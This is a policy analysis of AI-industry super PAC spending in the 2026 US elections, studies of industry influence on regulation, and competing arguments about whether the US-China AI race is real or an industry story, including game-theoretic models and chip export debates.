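AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network against strict rules was Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The table combines figures from The Daily Beast, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

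| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other donors | Meta |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules | Candidates favourable to AI |
| Money received | $125 million | $80 million | $65 million, of which $25 million went back to Meta |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | Not reported in full |
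| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 | Not reported |

Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the super PACs, on condition that none of its money went to elections. This condition has a limited effect, because a group with other donors can spend the restricted money on advocacy and use the rest for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

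The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Sledge calculated from federal records that they spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. NDTV Profit put Public First's spending for him at $15 million and Leading the Future's spending against him at $8 million. Bores lost in June, even though his allies had outspent his opponents.

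That victory cost Leading the Future financial support. Brockman and his wife had already given $25 million, but he dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In an internal message quoted by Common Dreams, he told staff that the group "keeps reflecting on the company". His donations were personal, but they fit poorly with OpenAI's request for mandatory rules. Meta took back its $25 million the same summer, and its spokesperson explained the refunds only as "adjustments".

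Both networks then avoided most competitive races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge's interviewees thought the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A super PAC linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) called the spending the largest bet of its kind. Public First helped elect Wiener, who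 wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law.

The share of winners is a poor measure of either network's influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and some do not share its aims. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then publicly supported state AI regulation. A group that mainly wants to be heard may still consider the money well spent.

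Senate rules also favor opponents of new laws. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Public First therefore has to persuade far more senators than its rival, which needs only 41 to block a bill.

These totals omit other ways of buying influence. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the AI executives who met Trump had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him. Meta gave $5 million towards his White House ballroom. According to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, some people at Meta asked after the election whether its outreach had leaned too far towards the Republicans.

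### Two studies of industry influence

Public positions and campaign spending do not cover private conversations. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about these conversations in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, funders and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

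| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by defining which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

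The first row gives some support to critics of the safety framing. One interviewee worried that companies' voluntary safety policies "set the agenda for regulation", meaning that legislators may start from a company's published framework when they write a law. SB 53, passed the following year, requires large developers to publish such a framework.

Most interviewees, however, feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought AI companies had not yet earned enough from their products to care about shutting others out. That reason is much weaker now that Anthropic's revenue has grown so large. The other argued that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars, which is still a good objection at the frontier.

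Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Trade associations make this easier because a company can stay silent while its association opposes a bill. The public positions in the table of laws may therefore make the industry look friendlier to regulation than it was.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the list that interviewees saw may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

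The other study measured influence through news coverage. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing law, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two researchers coded each article separately, then resolved their differences. The team also recorded any argument that appeared to justify capture, and found at least one in 49 of the articles.

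The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. National interest came third and competitiveness fourth, with 12 articles. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is so dangerous that governments must regulate it. This weighs against the view that the safety framing is the industry's main story, although the researchers may have classed some safety talk as "ethics washing", one of their mechanisms.

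The numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three periods of AI summits and lawmaking. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Before discussion, the two coders marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44 and on none in the remaining 35.

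This much disagreement suggests that readers could easily differ over what counts as capture. The team agreed on its labels through discussion and had set out to study corporate influence, so another team might have reached a different total. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes any law. Their results are better evidence of which arguments reporters recorded. The national interest category included warnings about "falling behind" and "the AI race".

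## The charge that the China race is an industry story

When Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments in the news articles they studied, warnings about falling behind in an AI race belonged to the third most common category. Some critics say that technology companies did much to create the American belief in a race with China, and that they promote it because it brings them public money and discourages regulation. Several add that the belief could cause a real race. There is a good record of what the companies said and wanted, but it is much harder to show that their words changed American policy.

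### What companies asked for in China's name

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer takes this account from The New Yorker, which also reported that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The account relies on press reports of private conversations, and the official's conclusion doesn't establish what Altman believed.

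Mark Zuckerberg was courting the Chinese government in 2016, and went jogging around Tiananmen Square. Two years later, he wanted senators to leave Facebook's activities and size alone, and he publicly cited Chinese competition. When the Senate questioned him in April 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

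Zuckerberg still makes the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which he stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Companies that sell to the military wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, a data-analysis company whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2021, Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, which Transformer describes as full of industry insiders, recommended a fivefold rise in AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers.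 The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose only from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

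In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan.

In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. It asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, relief from state laws and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI had a financial interest in the copyright proposal regardless of China, because it was in dispute with American writers and publishers over whether it had to pay them. Still, if Chinese developers train on everything they can find and American ones cannot, the Americans may end up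 with worse models.

Other companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should win by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia argues that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position suits the company, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. They also mean different things by winning, so both could be sincere.

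### Who wrote the history

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, connects many of these episodes. It traces how the technology industry used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu, whose article in Transformer is largely based on the preprint, allows that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments.

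Hashim edits Transformer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation wants more attention on catastrophic risk, so it might welcome a history in which talk of a race with China blocks safety laws. But Liu also names think tanks that the foundation funded among those that persuaded the Biden administration to contain China. That part of the account is more credible because it doesn't serve the funder's interests.

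Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is narrower than the charge that companies invented rivalry with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he adds that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among companies based in the United States. If so, a company that asks Washington for help against China may mainly want help against other US companies.

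### From blocking laws to seeking support

The AI Now Institute argues that the way the industry invokes the race with China changed in about 2023. Before then, companies and their allies mostly invoked it to resist regulation. It was a leading argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a broad AI accountability bill. The institute calls the later phase the "AI arms race 2.0", in which the government also supports the leading companies through investment, subsidies and export controls.

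Defeating a privacy bill only preserves a company's existing freedom, while public investment and military contracts give the government a stake in the company's survival. The AI Now Institute says AI companies could become too strategically important to fail, like banks that are too big to fail. In the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, adds that the race helps companies avoid safety scrutiny of military AI while they win favour by promising unproven technology.

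The change was less clear-cut than this account suggests. Altman was already asking for billions in 2017, and OpenAI was still asking for relief from state laws in 2025. Companies seem to have added requests for support to their older requests to be left alone.

The AI Now Institute also acknowledges that the second phase has hurt part of the industry. Export controls closed a large market to American chip makers and data-centre companies, leaving Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should build its own AI systems, which would give Nvidia many new customers.

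Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the case for deregulation on its own terms. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters reason that a country should accept less safety oversight now in order to get ahead, then use its lead to set the rules for everyone. For this to work, three things must be true:

- Moving faster must produce a lead that lasts.
- Regulation must slow developers enough to matter.
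- The security gained from the lead must outweigh the danger from unregulated AI.

Abiri doubts all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A supporter of racing could reply that a small lead makes each month of delay more harmful. But a country can hardly use a lead that disappears within months to impose rules on its rival, unless something decisive happens in that time, such as the runaway progress that Chan and colleagues consider.

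His evidence that regulation does little harm comes largely from environmental law, including a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is weaker evidence about AI, where regulation could threaten a lead measured in months, which clean-air rules seldom do. On the last assumption, he argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually remove the means of controlling AGI.

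Abiri thinks the idea survives because it serves powerful companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer simple stories. That may explain why people repeat the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the three assumptions are true.

### How talk of a race could start one

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the story of an AI race carried its own risks, beyond those of an actual race, as *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) notes. The fear is that the story will be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold.

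A simple game shows how this could happen. Two states each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI projects or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the payoffs are symmetric.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 1 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Each state ranks mutual restraint highest and restraining alone lowest, so its best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose American leaders think there is a 60% chance that China will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 on average, and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so they should restrain. At 40%, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so they should race. At 50%, the two choices are equally good.

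A campaign that lowered the estimate from 60% to 40% would therefore start a race, even if nothing in China had changed. Chinese leaders would see the Americans racing and conclude that they had to race too. The campaigners could then cite China's response as proof that they had been right.

In July 2025, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told those present that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, reported by Transformer, but it suggests that American rhetoric may weaken the case for restraint in China.

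Now swap two of the numbers, so that racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 1 |
| This state races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the scores are 2 and 1. Racing is always better by one point, however likely the rival is to hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Talk about China's intentions makes no difference in this game, because American leaders would race even if they were certain that China would not.

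A forecast about technology could still start a race without mentioning China's plans. The two games differ only in whether a state would rather win alone or have both sides hold back. Saying that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world makes winning alone look more valuable, while warning that nobody could control such a system makes it look less valuable. Neither claim can change the real consequences of racing, but leaders act on what they believe those consequences to be.

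### Which game the two states are in

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence resembles the first game, which they call a trust dilemma. They say a race could lead to war between great powers or to AI that nobody controls. Even a successful American project might put enough power in a few hands to endanger democracy at home. A state that took these dangers seriously would not want to race if it trusted its rival to hold back.

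Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state gets a payoff of 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side will show restraint is above 1 in 9. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less trust states need, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty could work even if inspectors missed some violations.

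In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If American leaders consider a Chinese system as bad as an uncontrolled one and want only to avoid these outcomes, they will build. If they had put the chance of a Chinese system at 5%, they would have waited. An exaggerated estimate of China's ambitions could lead a careful government to take a risk it would otherwise have refused.

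Opponents of a pause usually argue that it would be too risky for the United States to stop first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced investments of more than $53 billion and a plan to reach superintelligence.

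That may be a good objection to pausing alone, but it does not show which game the two states are in, because restraining alone is the worst outcome in both games. To show that racing is better whatever China does, the think tank would also have to show that the United States would gain more from racing alone than from a pause that China also observed. People tend to think it would if they expect the winner to control its AI and dominate its rivals, and to think it would not if they expect the winner to lose control. Which game applies therefore depends largely on the danger that the safety framing describes.

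*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this disagreement into a model. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. When leaders consider the harm tolerable and the two states are nearly level, both race. When leaders consider it worse, the states can face a problem of trust, and when they consider it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest.

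The model also includes a case that the tables above cannot show, because they put both states in the same position. A leading state may pause because it has a comfortable lead and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. Better communication would not solve this, since each state would already understand what the other was doing.

Roussel and colleagues also find that states have less reason to race when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Confident predictions that it is close could encourage a race even without mentioning China. Two members of the group list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, so they have reason to hope that a moratorium is feasible. But the group concedes that the room for one "currently appears limited", although they think rising concern about losing control is expanding it.

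### Whether the talk changed policy

Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some evidence suggests that officials pick up the argument from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that at the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, industry representatives linked light regulation to American values and competition with China, and several senators then made the same link. That order would be expected if the witnesses had persuaded the senators, but witnesses usually speak to what senators already care about. Even a senator who agrees with a witness may not vote differently as a result.

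Officials also had reasons of their own to compete with China. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, asked technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then came to focus on China as an authoritarian state. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin considers the resulting strategy incomplete and possibly dangerous, but accepts that it "reflects genuine strategic concerns".

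The chip controls of October 2022 are hard to explain as a favour to chip sellers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they targeted the computing power behind frontier models. Further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that a political consensus that put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals is now breaking down, partly because American technology companies want to sell abroad. If so, commercial pressure has sometimes weakened the policy of containing China.

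The timing in 2025 also makes it harder to attribute the race story to the companies. On January 23, Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". When the companies submitted suggestions that March, Google welcomed this goal in the same words and Anthropic endorsed the effort to strengthen American "dominance". To that extent, they were repeating the government's language. OpenAI's frequent references to China show what it thought the administration wanted to hear, which the administration had already made clear.

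However, the industry and the government had close ties by then. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks had invested in several technology companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google's parent company and Altman personally each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Companies could have influenced the January order through people like Kratsios, Krishnan and Sacks without submitting anything.

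The table compares five requests that people made in the name of the race with what happened next.

| Request | What happened | Other reasons for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's commission, 2021: tighter controls on chip-making equipment | Biden imposed them in 2022 | Officials feared military uses of AI and a Chinese lead in AGI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024: reject SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed the bill | He objected that it judged models by size and cost, not by how people used them |
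| OpenAI, March 2025: faster data centres, more government use of AI, fewer state rules | The July Action Plan supported all three | Trump had already chosen deregulation in January |
| Nvidia: freer sales of chips to China | The administration repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing H200 chips under certain conditions | Officials disagree about what winning means |
| Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025: pass it or lose to China | The Senate removed the ban | Amodei and others argued against it |

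Four of the five requests succeeded at least partly, but each success has another plausible explanation. These are also prominent cases rather than a random sample, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often the argument works. Better evidence would be a legislator's private record of changing position because of the argument, or a comparison of bills whose opponents mentioned China with similar bills whose opponents did not.

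Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Such groups are most persuasive when officials cannot check what they say. The intelligence officials who heard Altman's claim in 2017 had their own sources on China, and at least one decided it was a sales pitch. Most members of Congress are less able to judge a claim about a secret Chinese project, but they can judge what a bill would do to their own states. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race without it, but only one senator voted to keep the ban.

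## The case that the race is real

The United States could be in an AI race with China even though companies profit from talk of one. People who describe it as a race mean different things by winning. Some want the United States to reach AGI before China, some want other countries to build on American chips and models, and some want the American armed forces to adopt AI faster than China's. Each goal depends on different assumptions, and a policy that helps achieve one can set back another.

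### Reaching AGI first

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will hold what others call a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2014, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*.

Aschenbrenner reasons that a country with superintelligence could have the equivalent of billions of scientists, who might make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI could then become a lead of decades in weapons. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence might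 even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

Aschenbrenner fears that if China won the race, a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would never have to fear a coup or an uprising. He also fears a narrow American win. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to make its systems safer, but a two-month lead would leave no time for that. He therefore wants AI companies to guard their research from Chinese spies, build their data centres in the United States and work with the military, while the government keeps advanced chips from China. Once China could see that it was losing, he would have the United States offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

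In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes a similar strategy, an "entente" of democracies that would also use its lead to bargain but would rely more on attracting partners. The alliance would seek "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported it.

The argument holds only if superintelligence arrives soon, turns quickly into military power and stays under its owner's control. The Gulf War is imperfect evidence for the second condition, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would speed up production and that hacking might disable an army without any new weapons.

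A harder problem is that a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent within months has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this and expects the early incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". His strategy therefore becomes more dangerous the more Beijing believes his prediction. Lawfare pointed out that he also had money at stake, since he was raising an investment fund based on his thesis.

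### Selling the American stack

Sacks's version of winning does not need AGI. The "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Trump administration claimed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits (passage reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology", according to the White House (2025).

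This argument depends on customers finding it hard to switch. Programmers write software for the chips their customers own, and more software makes those chips more attractive to the next customer. Chip sales also pay for the development of better chips. The United States would lose if most countries built their hospitals, banks and government offices on Chinese chips and models, even if American laboratories still had the most capable AI.

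The resulting policy is to sell as widely as possible. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan's text, includes a programme to export complete packages of hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", with help from government lenders. Trump signed an order on these exports when the plan came out.

Vivek Chilukuri of the Washington think tank CNAS wrote that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that talk of "dominance" makes them worry more. Customers who fear that Washington might cut off their supply have a reason to buy elsewhere.

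### Adopting AI in the armed forces

A country that leads in both AI models and sales could still lose a war. Testifying to the Senate as Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025) warned in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the United States could "sprint ahead" on frontier models and "still lose the marathon" if its government and companies were slow to use them.

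In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) makes the military case with evidence from Ukraine, where he reports that drones now cause 70% to 80% of Russian casualties. He thinks AI is becoming necessary because people cannot direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, or react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and updates them within weeks. The Pentagon planned to increase production to 300,000 by 2027, and Ukraine could make that many in 15 to 30 days.

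On this view, losing the race means fighting China with too few weapons and with software that takes years to update. Ferguson wants American and allied drone factories, data centres to direct the drones, and military AI trained on Ukrainian battlefield data. In its Action Plan, the administration promised to adopt AI "aggressively" in the armed forces and to give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in an emergency.

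The evidence that drones matter is strong, but it is less relevant to frontier models. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, but he doesn't say how many are military, and much of the advantage he describes comes from factories. He adds that China lacks battlefield data because it has not fought a war since 1979. He discloses that he owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, which could gain from the spending he recommends.

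| | Reach AGI first | Sell the American stack | Adopt AI fastest in the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main premise | A short lead in AI becomes lasting dominance | Customers rarely switch once they have chosen a system | Victory depends on what armies can use, not on the best laboratory model |
| What counts as losing | China builds superintelligence first, or is close behind | Most countries depend on Chinese chips and models | Chinese forces have more and better AI weapons |
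| Main policy | Protect research and slow China down | Promote exports | Buy, test and update AI weapons faster |
| Advanced chips for China | Deny them | Sell some, so that Chinese developers stay on American technology | Deny them, since civilian chips can also serve the military |

### Whether to sell chips to China

A simple example shows how the goals conflict. According to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Huawei's 2026 chips will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 units of computing power, and Huawei makes 4 and sells them all in China. If the United States bans Nvidia's sales to China, the rest of the world gets 25 times as much new computing power as China. If Nvidia sells China 10 units, China gets 14 and the rest of the world gets 90, so the ratio falls to about 6.

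Someone racing to AGI would regard the sale as a disaster. But Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would rise from nothing to 71%, which someone counting market share would regard as a victory. (The example leaves out other chip makers, smuggling and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

People who favour selling American chips to China hope that Chinese developers will come to depend on them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve its own. Chhabra replied that the Chinese Communist Party wants independence, and that the only "addiction" it will accept is other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He argued that American chips would let China's AI industry keep growing until Huawei could replace them. He opposed sales of Nvidia's H200, which the administration later allowed with conditions. Anthropic adds that Beijing was already spending heavily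 on its own chip industry before the export controls began, so selling it chips now would probably not make it stop.

That is good evidence that the dependence would be temporary. Whether it would still be worth having depends largely on when AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, China would gain extra computing power at a critical time. If it is decades away, China will probably have good chips of its own by then whatever Washington does, and the income from sales could help American companies stay ahead.

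The Action Plan calls for denying "foreign adversaries" advanced computing power, with location checks on exported chips and new controls on parts for chip-making machines. An official could follow it faithfully by selling chips to the rest of the world but not to China, so the plan does not settle the dispute in Sacks's favour.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper combines all three goals. The company describes a contest over the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political resilience. It considers intelligence the most important of these. It has doubts about the word "race" because there may be no point at which one side wins for good.

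Anthropic claims that democracies have a large and growing lead in computing power. It expects Huawei's output to be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Yet it says American models are only "several months" ahead.

Its explanation is that Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting others in Southeast Asia, and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on American models' answers. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The two scenarios differ mainly in whether governments stop these practices.

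| | Governments act | Governments do not act, or loosen controls |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in 2028 | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | Chinese companies sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese AI spreads, especially in poorer countries |
| Hacking | American AI helps democracies repair their systems | Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure |
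| Who sets the rules | Democracies | Authoritarian governments have much more influence |

Anthropic asks the government to close gaps in controls on chips, overseas data centres and chip-making tools, and to spend more on enforcement. It also wants support for exports of American AI and a law making clear that unauthorised training on American models is illegal. When the paper appeared, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

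Anthropic would gain from all of these measures. Chinese developers compete with it, often at lower prices, and the law it wants would protect its main product from imitation. Chips that China cannot buy are available to Anthropic and other American companies. But Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

The paper's strongest evidence is on computing power. It includes statements by executives at leading Chinese laboratories that a chip shortage is holding them back. The executives had little reason to exaggerate this in public, since saying it encourages Washington to keep its export controls on chips.

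The claim that more computing power would produce a longer lead is weaker. If a huge advantage in chips has produced a lead of only several months, either evasion explains the difference or computing power matters less than Anthropic thinks. The company does not show how much evasion has helped Chinese developers, or how it arrived at its figure of 12 to 24 months. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, considers a lasting lead unlikely because Chinese laboratories tend to trail by only months, at a fraction of the cost.

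The paper also leaves out other plausible futures. China could catch up despite tighter controls, through better methods or theft. It could respond to the controls by restricting the rare earths and magnets that American industry needs. Or the United States could get its two-year lead and then lose control of its own AI.

A short lead can still be worth having. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, which helped Firefox's developers fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit those bugs. This is good evidence that being months ahead matters in hacking, even without superintelligence.

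Anthropic's figures also weaken the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the burden of such rules "too small to matter". If the United States had 11 times China's computing power and American developers spent 2% of theirs on safety tests, the ratio would fall only to 10.8. A long wait for government approval would be a more serious burden.

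### The case against AI arms control

If both countries fear an uncontrolled race, they could agree to limit it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would break any such agreement while the United States kept it. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

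They say American courts and institutions would enforce a treaty at home but the Chinese Communist Party would block enforcement in China, so China would catch up while the United States stood still. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements, and claim that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations.

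They also consider verification almost impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. Ferguson agrees, and points out that governments could hide or falsify software and that each side could use inspections to spy on the other.

According to the paper, Claude largely wrote the section containing most of the verification argument, using ideas from one author's conversation with it. Claude is made by Anthropic, which campaigns for chip controls. The argument may still be right, but Claude's contribution does not count as a further expert opinion in its favour.

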